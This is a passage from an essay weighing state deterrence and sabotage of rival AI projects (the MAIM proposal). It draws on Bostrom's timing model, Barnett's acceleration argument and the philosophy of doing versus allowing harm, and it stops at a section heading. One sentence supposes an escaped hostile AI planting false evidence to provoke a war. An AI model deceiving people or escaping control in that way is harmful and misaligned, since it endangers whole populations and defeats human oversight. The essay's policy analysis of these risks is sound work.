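In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis describes two ways A might respond. Deterrence by denial persuades B that it will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades B that it will end up worse off even if it succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, and Abecassis thinks it would only cause delay. In the tabletop exercises he describes, which he says were a small sample, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides kept going more slowly. A delay is a small sacrifice for a chance at world dominance, so A would probably also have to threaten to punish B by attacking things unrelated to AI, which would carry a much higher risk of war.

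Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat would be useful even against a rival determined to continue. B would have to divert money from research to protection. It might also choose safer methods if it knew that a recursion would provoke the harshest response. And if B ignored every warning, other states would have proof of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Slowing B down helps if researchers use the time to make AI safer. But if sabotage has already failed, the next steps presumably involve more force, which is what Abecassis feared.

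### Seeing what the other side is doing

A also has to know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways of getting this wrong. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that mattered more. When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, senior officials in Washington said they were surprised, partly because the model had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors.

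Arnold fears that uncertainty would push both sides to move early. If one state thinks the other is about to attack, it has a reason to attack first, and the other state knows this. Inspections would help, and the original paper suggests that threats of sabotage could give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the state making the threat needs inspections to know when its threat applies.

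Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be more time than the critics allow, since on most projections, they say, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that a threat needs an exact trigger. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has brought down the power grid. But Americans would notice if the power went off, and the uncertainty is about how they would respond, whereas a state watching a rival's AI development might be unsure whether the rival had done anything at all.

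Their other reply is that misjudgement is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is partly fair, since A would be spying on B and worrying about the results anyway. But a state that has threatened to attack may act on a misreading that might otherwise only have worried it, or feel that it must act to keep its threats believable. The RAND authors warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

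Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also make its society and its AI systems harder to damage, much as Frelinger and Mueller recommend. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different speeds in different fields, so neither country would reach a point where it must strike or submit. If he is wrong about that, the promise will be hard to keep.

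Mazarr's plan does not combine easily with MAIM. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it. A rival that had adopted MAIM could see these defenses as a bid for dominance and attack because of them.

Abecassis would move the red line back to something A can see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That would give A more warning, though he accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could even dismantle data centres and chip factories, so that a secret project would take longer. MAIM would then look a lot like the ban that MIRI wants.

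### If only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to deterrence, because it might slow AI development and give safety research more time. But they worry that spies and hackers could lose the ability to do much damage, because governments will guard AI projects better as the stakes rise, and the projects may have AIs that find and repair weaknesses faster than outsiders can exploit them. A could then threaten only missile strikes.

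Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine that A wrongly believes its rival, B, is training its most advanced system in a particular building. B may have encouraged the mistake by starting to hide its work. To keep its threats credible, A considers firing on the building, which could start a nuclear war. The RAND authors doubt that even missiles would be enough because, they say, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

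AI became far better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. This helps the case for MAIM, because A may be able to sabotage a project without bombing it. But B can use the same ability to find the holes in its own defences, and because B is ahead, it will probably have the better AI. A's cyber threats might then be weakest when B is closest to superintelligence.

The advice against fortifying AI projects is partly an answer to this problem. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage a large underground data centre if a rival tried to build one. That might keep the milder threats effective for longer, but A would be threatening B over a construction site, before B had endangered anyone. The commenter agrees that poor visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD.

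Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an uncontrolled race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They think deterrence would be temporary, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim it would be permanent either, but they hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

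### Intending what it would be wrong to do

If B gives up its project because A threatened it, A has engaged in coercive prevention, even if it never fired a shot. A might call this restraint, and it is restraint compared with bombing B.

People have long debated whether it is wrong to make such threats with nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the American theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody died on the roads because every driver had found a baby tied to his front bumper. No baby was hurt, but this would be a monstrous way to make people drive carefully. Michael Walzer pointed out in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that people living under nuclear deterrence, unlike the babies, are not restrained and can lead normal lives. The same would be true of people in C under MAIM, so any complaint they have must be about what A intends or the danger A puts them in.

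The complaint about intention relies on the seemingly obvious principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows would be wrong. If bombing B would be wrong, and A sincerely intends to do it unless B stops, then A is already doing wrong, even if B does stop.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued against this principle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He described a defender who can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate if it comes. Retaliating would be wrong because it would kill a great many innocent people, but the intention will very probably prevent the attack and so never be acted on. Kavka concluded that it could be right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out.

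He thought we normally condemn bad intentions because they lead to bad acts. An intention to retaliate is unusual because it also has effects of its own, mainly preventing the situation in which anyone would retaliate. If he was right, a good and rational person could not sincerely intend to retaliate, because she would know she had decisive reasons not to do it. She might have to make herself a worse person to form the intention and protect people.

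Jeff McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985) treats the principle as a presumption against deterrence, not an absolute ban. It would be hard to insist that nobody may form a wrongful intention even if that were the only way to avert an enormous catastrophe. On this approach, A's intention counts against its threat, but A may still be justified if the threat prevents something bad enough.

The paradox may not arise for much of the ladder. If A would be justified in quietly sabotaging B's work, as the self-defence view allows, A does nothing wrong by intending to. It does arise at the top, where A threatens strikes that could start a nuclear war.

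Even there, MAIM differs from Kavka's example, in which the defender would gain nothing by retaliating after the attack. A could still stop B's project by bombing it, which makes A's threat easier to believe and perhaps easier to justify, but also makes A more likely to carry it out. Kavka could defend the threat because the defender would probably never have to act, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect that some early sabotage may be needed to show B that it has crossed a line.

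A could avoid the wrongful intention by bluffing, but a state cannot easily bluff, because its officers have to plan the strike and be ready to launch it. A later president might also find the plans ready and intend to use them.

### What the threat costs C

People in C care about what happens if B refuses, and may not care much whether A is sincere. A's threat imposes a risk on them equal to the chance that it fails multiplied by the harm that would follow. They bear that risk from the day A commits to the threat, even if B later gives in.

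Some invented figures help compare the risk the threat creates with the risk it removes. Left alone, B's project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If B gives in, that risk disappears. If B refuses, A strikes, which cuts the project's risk to 5 per cent but creates a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war.

| | Risk of war | Risk from B's AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0% | 10% | 10% |
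| A makes a threat that has an 80% chance of working | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| A makes a threat that has a 20% chance of working | 8% | 4% | 12% |

The totals are approximate and treat the two disasters as equally bad. On these figures, the threat makes C safer if its chance of working is above about one in three. If someone thinks B's project has only a 2 per cent chance of causing disaster, the threat would need to work more than 80 per cent of the time. The critics' doubts about credibility matter morally as well as strategically, because a threat that B is unlikely to believe endangers C for little benefit.

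The second row also makes A's position look better than it is. If MAIM only delays B's project, that project or another like it will return. If the delay lets researchers halve the danger but not remove it, the row's total rises from 3 per cent to 7. For Delaney, the value of a successful threat depends on how much the delay reduces the danger and on how good a future shared between the United States and China would be. A should also add the chance that it attacks by mistake even though B obeys, as in Arnold's example of the cloud-computing service. Under MAIM, B also makes threats, and those can fail too.

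Hendrycks and Khoja would object to the first row, where A makes no threat and the risk of war is zero. They think a race to superintelligence would frighten states into sabotage or war even without a threat. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. If the risk of war without a clear threat were, say, 5 per cent, a threat that reduced it to 2 per cent would help protect C from war as well as from AI.

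That is a good argument for C's diplomats, who have to treat A's fears as given and might reasonably prefer clear threats to sudden attacks. It is a worse argument for A, because much of the war risk in the first row would come from A's own decision to attack. A can't justify threatening B by saying that it would otherwise have bombed B without warning.

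## The case that coercion is itself the imposition

Suppose country A decides that superintelligence is too dangerous and closes its own laboratories. People in country C lose whatever those laboratories would have discovered, but A never owed them its discoveries, and country B may still offer them something similar. Now suppose A also threatens to bomb B's data centres. People in C may die in the war that follows if B defies the threat, and they lose B's discoveries as well as A's if B obeys, though they agreed to neither the risk nor the loss.

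On this view, A showed restraint when it closed its own laboratories, but stopped showing it when it threatened B. A objects that B is risking other people's lives without their consent, yet A does the same by threatening B, a nuclear power. A also decides on behalf of a cancer patient in C that she will go without a treatment B might have sold her.

The objection about lost benefits and the objection about war come mostly from different people. The first appeals to people who think AI's benefits are large and its risks tolerable, because nobody loses much by going without superintelligence's cures if it would probably kill everyone. The objection about war also appeals to people who fear AI but think force would add to the danger.

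### Deaths during a delay

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues for developing AI faster because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people now alive. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. He writes that a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved.

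*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million in ten years. That figure looks too high as an estimate of the lives AI could save, because AI would have to end every cause of death at once to save all those people. But even a third of that number would be more than any war has killed.

Barnett thinks a year's delay would be clearly worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a decade's delay would not be worthwhile if it cut the risk by only one point. A simple count of lives supports both judgments. With eight billion people alive, each point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, while a year's delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths. So a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk by more than about 0.8 of a point.

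That seems a low bar, but Barnett doubts that delay would reduce the risk much. Planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and he thinks AI is improving in the same way. He also considers extinction very unlikely, and in a later discussion he admits that his case "depends in large part on the risk being low".

Yudkowsky would answer that trial and error with a superintelligence could be fatal. A commenter called titotal, replying to Barnett, objects more modestly that if people adapt to a technology by living with it, they need time, and rapid change gives them less. Barnett's examples support using AI widely, but they do not show that faster development is safer.

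The "longtermist" argument in Barnett's title is that the far future matters so much that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs billions of present lives. He replies that nobody can predict a policy's effects that far ahead. He adds that AIs that wiped out humanity might build a civilisation of their own, so the future would not necessarily be empty. Barnett accepts that the deaths of the people in C would be a disaster, but he thinks we should weigh the living people AI might kill against the living people it might save.

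Barnett also denies that caution is neutral, since slowing a whole society down usually takes coercion. He would start from a presumption of liberty, and he compares forcing AI companies to pause with holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Someone who objects to a government stopping its own companies has even more reason to object when it bombs another country's. But a presumption of liberty does not protect a man mixing explosives in his kitchen, so this argument also depends on the risk from AI being low.

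### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, but in the new paper he argues that people alive today might rationally accept a high chance of catastrophe. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do, because people who never get superintelligence will still die of age and disease.

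His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

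where *x* is the chance of catastrophe. The break-even value of *x* is about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom claims only that a 97 per cent risk would not lower people's life expectancy on these assumptions, not that they should accept it. As he points out, few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. And if they can launch later, when the risk is lower, their options are not limited to launching now or never.

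His next model allows for waiting. People keep dying during a delay, but safety research cuts the remaining risk by some fraction every year. The best delays appear below, first with all years of life counting equally and then with a 3 per cent discount rate, which gives less weight to years further in the future.

| Yearly cut in remaining risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
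|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now; launch now | Launch now; never | Launch now; never |
| 1% | Launch now; launch now | Launch now; 29 years | 14 years; 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months; 2.6 years | 9.4 years; 11.3 years | 13.8 years; 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years; 2.6 years | 3.9 years; 3.9 years | 4.6 years; 4.6 years |

In the row where research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, a starting risk of 50 per cent falls by about five points in the first year. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, and about half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so that year's deaths offset only a little over one point of the gain. Waiting remains worthwhile until the yearly gain and loss are equal, after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19 per cent.

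Discounting usually favours waiting because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. It can instead favour launching sooner if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because waiting postpones the improvement.

The result of Bostrom's model depends heavily on the death rate. He chose 2.5 per cent a year so that people would have 40 years left on average, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. His model therefore has people dying about three times too fast in the early years of a delay. With 0.8 per cent in his formula, the eight-month delay in the table becomes about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the people now alive will die faster as they age. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific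 numbers, and the model's sensitivity to the death rate supports that advice.

### When to pause, and how a pause can fail

Bostrom also asks when a pause would do the most good. Safety researchers today have to guess what a superintelligence will be like. Once a system is ready to deploy, they can test it and perhaps use it to help with the research. He expects safety work to go fastest in the first months after that point. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

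This weakens the case for stopping B early. MIRI's cap on training runs and Abecassis's red line on advanced chips would both apply long before AGI, when, on Bostrom's assumptions, a delay adds less safety than a later one would. There is still a case for an early limit, because a pause at the last moment depends on B stopping when AGI is within reach.

The best delay also depends on ordinary death rates. If researchers became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because fewer people would die in that time than in ten years at present rates. The best delay would be shorter if the world became more dangerous, and one of his examples is a major war over AI. A's threats could therefore weaken the case for the delay they are meant to secure.

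Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Developers might move to less cooperative states or work in secret. Governments might exempt their armed forces, or accuse one another of cheating and end up in a conflict. Enforcement might need so much surveillance and control that it led towards totalitarian rule. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended, or the pause might never end. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, and several involve a pause that fails. But A could cause most of them by putting pressure on B.

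Bostrom finds a pause more attractive when a leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work. Nobody has to enforce that kind of pause, and it ends when a competitor catches up. Government bans and international prohibitions could last longer, but they bring more of the dangers he lists. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he does not discuss whether one state may bomb another's data centres. He adds to the case against coercion by describing what people might lose while they wait.

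### Would the patient agree?

Jan Kulveit, replying to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, objects that Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom counts the length and quality of people's lives, but people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Patients can refuse an operation even if it would raise their life expectancy. Nobody has asked C's people whether they want this one, so the comparison gives B no more right to operate than it gives A to stop the operation.

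Another commenter says that the assumptions settle the answer in advance, because if only existing people matter and only AI can give them enormously long lives, they should naturally take great risks to get it. Bostrom answers that he is examining one moral view at a time and would not endorse this one all things considered. He adds that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours speed.

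A reader who posts as DaystarEld objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom shows that such a breakthrough could considerably change the best date for superintelligence, but he leaves it out of his main calculations. Someone who is 30 today might live to see much better medicine without taking any risk from superintelligence. DaystarEld therefore thinks the paper mainly represents people over 60 with cancer and no family.

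Bostrom replies that progress on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Barnett is more doubtful, because he thinks medical advances need a whole economy behind them. MRI scanners, for example, needed plants that could produce liquid helium on a large scale. He therefore expects general-purpose AI workers to do more for health than specialised medical AI. Neither man gives a probability that AI short of superintelligence will speed up progress on ageing, and a young person's best choice depends heavily on that probability.

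Fast development could also hurt the people who are supposed to benefit. They might lose their jobs before governments could respond, or a few people might gain enormous power. One LessWrong commenter fears that powerful people will make AI obey them and then dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's formula gives life after a successful launch a positive value, so it can't represent a life worse than death, which no one would want to live for 1,400 years.

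In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom set out to examine.

### Reassuring a frightened rival

A country whose rival is considering attacking it out of fear could try to make itself less frightening. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI policy institute, and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examine this option for the United States in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). By restraint, they mean that the United States would decide not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if its AI made that easy, and would try to convince them of this. It would not have to give up powerful AI.

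Hendrycks and Khoja treat such promises as worthless. Patell and Guest accept that a simple promise may not be worth much. American voters might not punish a president who broke his word to a foreign enemy, especially if America gained by it. Other countries can normally punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, but they might not be able to do this to a country that dominated them. Leaders are also replaced, and holding power may change them.

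So Patell and Guest look for promises that would be hard or impossible to break. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AIs should behave. It could use hardware that blocks certain dangerous capabilities, or change the rules on how officials use AI and on who may take the country to war. Some of these ideas depend on technology that does not yet exist. Patell and Guest think these measures would probably not be enough if rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and meant to use it against them.

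But rivals will probably not be certain. They may doubt that AI can bring such power, that America is close to having it, or that America would use it to destroy them. If a rival puts the chance of each at 50 per cent, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is one in eight. If America can reassure the rival about its intentions enough to halve the last figure, the chance of all three falls to one in sixteen. That might be enough to persuade the rival not to start a war, and the reassurance need only last until the rival catches up.

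For C, this is clearly better than sabotage if it works, since B's project continues and the danger of war falls. Patell and Guest present it as one option that governments should consider alongside the others, not as the best one. Its main limitation is that it addresses only one of A's fears, since B's promise not to conquer anyone doesn't help if B loses control of its AI.

### Safety work instead of threats

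*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers: loss of control, a rival overtaking the United States, and the race causing a war. A race could push governments to hand more nuclear decisions to machines. It could also make the balance of power harder to judge, because AI is harder to count than missiles and a secret cyberattack might already have crippled one side's forces. Each country might then go to war expecting to win.

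Rendall and colleagues want the United States to focus on making AI safer, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. They argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American threats could do more harm than good, because Chinese leaders who learned that Washington was planning to bomb their data centres would have a new reason to build more of them and to hide them.

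These writers mainly oppose racing. They do not object to every form of pressure, and two of them were fairly sympathetic to deterrence in *Against racing to AGI*. They prefer safety work because they think it will make people safer, and they could change their minds if China did start to race.

Critics who also worry about AI have objected to Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes on practical grounds. If Beijing ordered Washington to close its leading AI companies within six months or see their data centres bombed, Washington would almost certainly refuse, partly because giving in would invite more demands. It would probably speed up its AI research and move it somewhere safer. When the six months ran out, Beijing would have to back down or risk nuclear war, and AI would be no safer either way.

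A treaty doesn't solve this problem if the country under threat has nuclear weapons and hasn't signed. Yudkowsky would reply that the threat is more credible when the United States and China make it together, as in his North Korean example. That is plausible, but if the two countries agreed about the danger, they would also have better options, such as spending vastly more on safety research or cutting off a defiant country's chips. And if a hostile AI had already escaped, a policy of bombing suspected data centres would let it start a war by planting false evidence.

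All this matters less to someone who thinks everyone will otherwise die, since even a threat that will probably fail may then be worth making. It matters more to someone who thinks fear of an attack would make B less careful.

### If B goes ahead anyway

The main weakness in the case for self-restraint is that even if A closes all its laboratories, people in C can still die because of B. This is not much of a problem for Barnett, because he expects B's AI to do C more good than harm. But that only repeats his estimate of the risk, which people who fear B's project will not accept.

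In Bostrom's view, if A is ahead of its rival B, it can spend its lead on safety, though he thinks any lead at present is only a few months. If the two are level, he suggests that both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. If B is ahead and refuses to stop, A's restraint achieves little. Bostrom would then compare the remaining risk with what people stand to gain, and under many of his assumptions he would accept a risk that most people would find alarming.

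Patell and Guest point out that a government that feels threatened might develop AI recklessly to keep up. Reassuring it could therefore reduce the danger from its AI as well as the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues can also reply that A's behaviour affects B's plans. These are good reasons to try reassurance and cooperation early, but they don't help if B has heard the promises and the safety advice and is going ahead anyway.

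At that point, someone who still opposes force can say that B is responsible for B's risks and A for its own bombs, but it's hard to believe that this settles the matter if B's project will probably kill everyone, including A's own citizens. A better argument is that force would cause more deaths than it prevented. Suppose a strike would delay B by two years and carry a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. On Bostrom's figure for daily deaths, the delay would lead to at most 124 million deaths. The risk of war would add another 200 million expected deaths. To prevent more deaths than it caused, the strike would have to cut the risk of extinction by about four percentage points.

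This strike is hard to justify, more because of the danger of war than because of the lost cures. Someone who thinks B's project has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone might still expect a two-year delay to cut that risk by four percentage points, but only if B used the time to make its AI safer. If B spent the two years rebuilding in a bunker and then rushed to catch up, C would have faced the danger of war and lost the cures without becoming any safer.

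A also could not assume that everyone in C would want it to attack, even if the calculation favoured an attack. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A dying woman and her healthy grandson could agree on every probability and still want A to do opposite things if each put their own interests first.

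## Whether blocking a benefit is doing harm or failing to help

If country A stops an AI project in country B that would have led to a cure for cancer, and a patient in country C dies before anyone else finds one, her family may say that A killed her, while A will say that cancer did. If the family is right, A needs a stronger justification, because doing harm usually requires more justification than failing to help.

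### The surgeon and the scientist

Barnett and another commenter argued about whether blocking a benefit is harm in a 2026 LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence. Barnett had written that pausing AI development would probably cause "grave harm" to billions of people now alive. He said that if he got cancer and somebody stopped researchers from finding the cure in time, that person would have harmed him. He would still die, even if the cure were called a forgone benefit.

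The other commenter thought "harm" was the wrong word for blocking a benefit. A cancer patient can sue the factory that released a carcinogen, but she can't sue a scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure, or the agency that refused him a grant. Barnett replied that a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient the surgeon would have saved, and that a government that forces AI companies to pause likewise harms the people their AI would have cured.

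The commenter agreed about the gunman but did not think force was the reason, since a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone to do anything. Someone who makes a scientist retire early harms the scientist, but not the people who might have benefited from his later work. The commenter later conceded that a patient who dies is harmed, but blamed the disease. On this view, saying that regulation "causes harm" unfairly makes it harder to justify. The commenter noticed that Bostrom had been careful to write about "costs" instead.

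Barnett's two points are hard to reconcile. If all that matters to the patient is that she died, it makes no difference to her whether A wrecked B's laboratory or closed its own. Yet Barnett also says that blocking progress by force is fundamentally different from declining to contribute to it. Without that difference, his complaint would also apply to every scientist who retires early.

The lawsuit test is also unreliable. In *Can You Sue A Drug Company For Not Inventing Faster?*, Pipes criticizes a case in which tens of thousands of plaintiffs say Gilead should have brought a potentially safer drug to market sooner. They blame Gilead's existing drug for their side effects, so their complaint isn't only about slow research, but they are suing because the company didn't produce the newer drug quickly enough. And even if no court would hear a patient's claim against A for bombing B, that would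 hardly show that the bombing was harmless.

A better explanation of the disagreement is that the surgeon has agreed to operate on a particular person, and the operation is about to save her. The scientist has no patients and may never discover anything. B's project starts out like the scientist's work and becomes more like the surgeon's as it gets closer to treating people. If A stops an early training run, nobody can say whom it would have saved. But if A destroys a system that is designing a drug for one woman's tumour, it's hard to see how A differs from the gunman.

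### Whose barrier is it?

Philosophers have long debated cases in which one person removes what would have saved another. Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article on abortion began the modern debate, looks at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. On her account, a person does harm by starting that sequence or by keeping it going when it would have stopped, and only allows harm by failing to stop it or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it. Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (2012), a survey of these theories, quotes one of Foot's examples: we think it worse to murder someone for the price of a winter coat than to withhold the same money from Oxfam.

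The sequence of events that kills the patient in C is the cancer. A did not start the cancer, and B's AI is at most an obstacle to it. On the usual reading of Foot's test, A therefore only allows the patient to die, even if A uses a bomb to remove the obstacle. The philosopher Warren Quinn gives the opposite answer. He asks whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act, and dropping a bomb is an action.

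Blocking a benefit does harm in some cases and only fails to help in others. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, McMahan (1993) imagines someone jumping from a burning building towards a net a firefighter has just put in place. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, he kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he only lets the jumper die. By McMahan's test, removing protection counts as allowing harm only if whoever removes it also provided it, and the protection either still needs their help or has not yet started to work. Someone who wrecks someone else's AI project did not provide that project, so by this test they do harm.

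To rule out the enemy's malice as the explanation for this example, Woollard describes a man who needs a net to save his wife from another burning building. If he takes his own net from under the jumper, he allows the jumper to die, which Woollard thinks is permissible. If he takes the jumper's net, he does harm, though his motive is the same. In later work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she ties this distinction to ownership. She argues that our bodies and belongings would not really be ours if other people could damage them at will, or if we always had to use them to meet other people's needs.

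B's AI belongs to neither A nor the patient, so this pair of cases does not settle whether A harms her or fails to help her. Until B has sold or promised her a treatment, A takes away something that B might have given her, and it wrongs B as the owner. But once a hospital in C has paid for a drug, A cannot sink the ship carrying it and claim merely to have let the patients die. Ownership may not explain everything, however. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book, argues that her theory seems unable to account for some clear cases of doing harm.

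Matthew Hanser thinks that preventing a person from being saved is different from both killing and letting die. In one of his examples, someone moves a rock that would have stopped a car from going over a cliff. He counts this as doing harm, but no worse than letting someone die if other things are equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks other things are not equal if the victim needed something that did not belong to the person who took it away. On this view, A needs a stronger reason to wreck B's project than to close its own, though not necessarily as strong a reason as it would need to kill the patient.

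Hanser adds that someone prevents a rescue only if it would otherwise have happened. A can therefore deny preventing the rescue of almost any individual patient, since she would probably have died even if B had carried on. This argument works less well for a whole population. If B's project would have saved 1% of a million patients, A has prevented 10,000 rescues.

### Does the difference matter?

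Shelly Kagan argues that the most tempting ways to distinguish doing harm from failing to help all fail, and he therefore doubts that the distinction matters. Under one test, a person does harm if the victim would have been better off had that person never existed. Kagan imagines a king's younger son who squanders his inheritance and then starves because his elder brother, now king, refuses him food. Without his brother, he would have inherited the throne, so by this test the king did him harm, though the king plainly only let him starve.

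The test also fails when applied to AI. Suppose B could not have built its project without A's discoveries. If A had never existed, there would have been no project and no cure, so by this test A would not be harming the patient even if A bombed the laboratory on the morning of her treatment.

If Kagan is right, A's critics can't say that A needs a stronger justification for wrecking B's project than for closing its own. But A could also no longer defend closing its laboratories by saying that it merely fails to help people. It would have to show that the closure prevents more deaths than it leads to.

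Quinn defends the distinction between doing harm and failing to help by arguing that, without it, your body would not really be yours. If others could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would belong to the community, to use as it saw fit. This is a powerful reason to protect a technician in B's data centre or a family near a military base in C. It is a weaker reason to protect the cancer patient, because A never touches her body and she had no right to B's work.

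The distinction can also be outweighed when enough lives are at stake. On the last page of his article, McMahan considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole additional life that killing the one would save. People who think B's project will kill eight billion can make this argument much more strongly. Most defenders of the distinction would agree that preventing a large enough disaster can justify doing some harm. But they would still require much better evidence that the disaster was coming, and that A's attack would stop it, than they would from someone who was only refusing to help.

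### What A does to each of them

A single act of A's may count as doing harm to B and only allowing harm to people in C.

| Act | Harm to B | Lost cure in C | Risk of war in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closes its own project | None | Allowing | None that A creates |
| A declines to sell chips to B | B goes without A's goods, so at most allowing | Allowing | Slight |
| A sabotages B's training run | Doing | The tests disagree | A creates the risk, especially if B finds out |
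| A bombs B's data centre | Doing, including any killing | The tests disagree, as with sabotage | A creates a much larger risk |

By each of the tests for removing a barrier, the first act only allows the patient to die, because A provided the project, still has to run it and owns it. That doesn't always make closing the project right. Woollard points out that if a man took his own net away from a falling person because heat might damage its expensive frame, many people would call it murder. A would deserve much the same criticism if it shut down a nearly finished cure to save electricity.

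The project may also not belong to A's government. If private companies in A want to continue and the government stops them, it takes away someone else's net. Barnett's gunman example is more troubling here, and Barnett was talking about governments and AI companies. But A coerces only its own companies, so the ban is still abstaining with respect to other countries.

Declining to sell is also a fairly simple case when A owns the chips. B has no claim to them, and the patient's connection to them is even more distant. It would be different if A remotely disabled chips that B had already bought and installed. Those chips belong to B and work without further help from A, so on McMahan's test A would be doing harm.

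The theories disagree most about sabotage. A clearly harms B, but A allows the patient to die under Foot's test and harms her under McMahan's and Quinn's. Woollard's answer seems to depend on whether the patient had already acquired a right to the treatment. Hanser's view fits best because it explains why both sides on LessWrong sounded plausible. A takes a chance of rescue away from the patient by interfering with something that isn't A's, but in most cases she had only a hope of B's help and no right to it.

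The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland reach a similar conclusion. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid removing a barrier to it, and more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely letting harm happen. In studies they ran with Matthew Lindauer, ordinary people also treated removing a barrier as a separate kind of act.

The patient loses the cure whether B's project is bombed, sabotaged, or given up because of a threat. A threat is the closest match to Barnett's example, since his gunman never has to fire. Anyone who objects to bombing mainly because of the lost cures should therefore object just as much to successful sabotage or threats. Bombing is worse because it kills people in B and is more likely to start a war.

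A also cannot excuse itself by saying that another country would have wrecked B's project anyway. Frances Howard-Snyder describes an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin waits across the street, ready to shoot if the first hesitates. The victim would have died whatever the first assassin did, but the first assassin still killed him. A would have a better excuse if another laboratory had been about to offer the same cure, because then the patient would have lost nothing.

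### Why the risk of war is different

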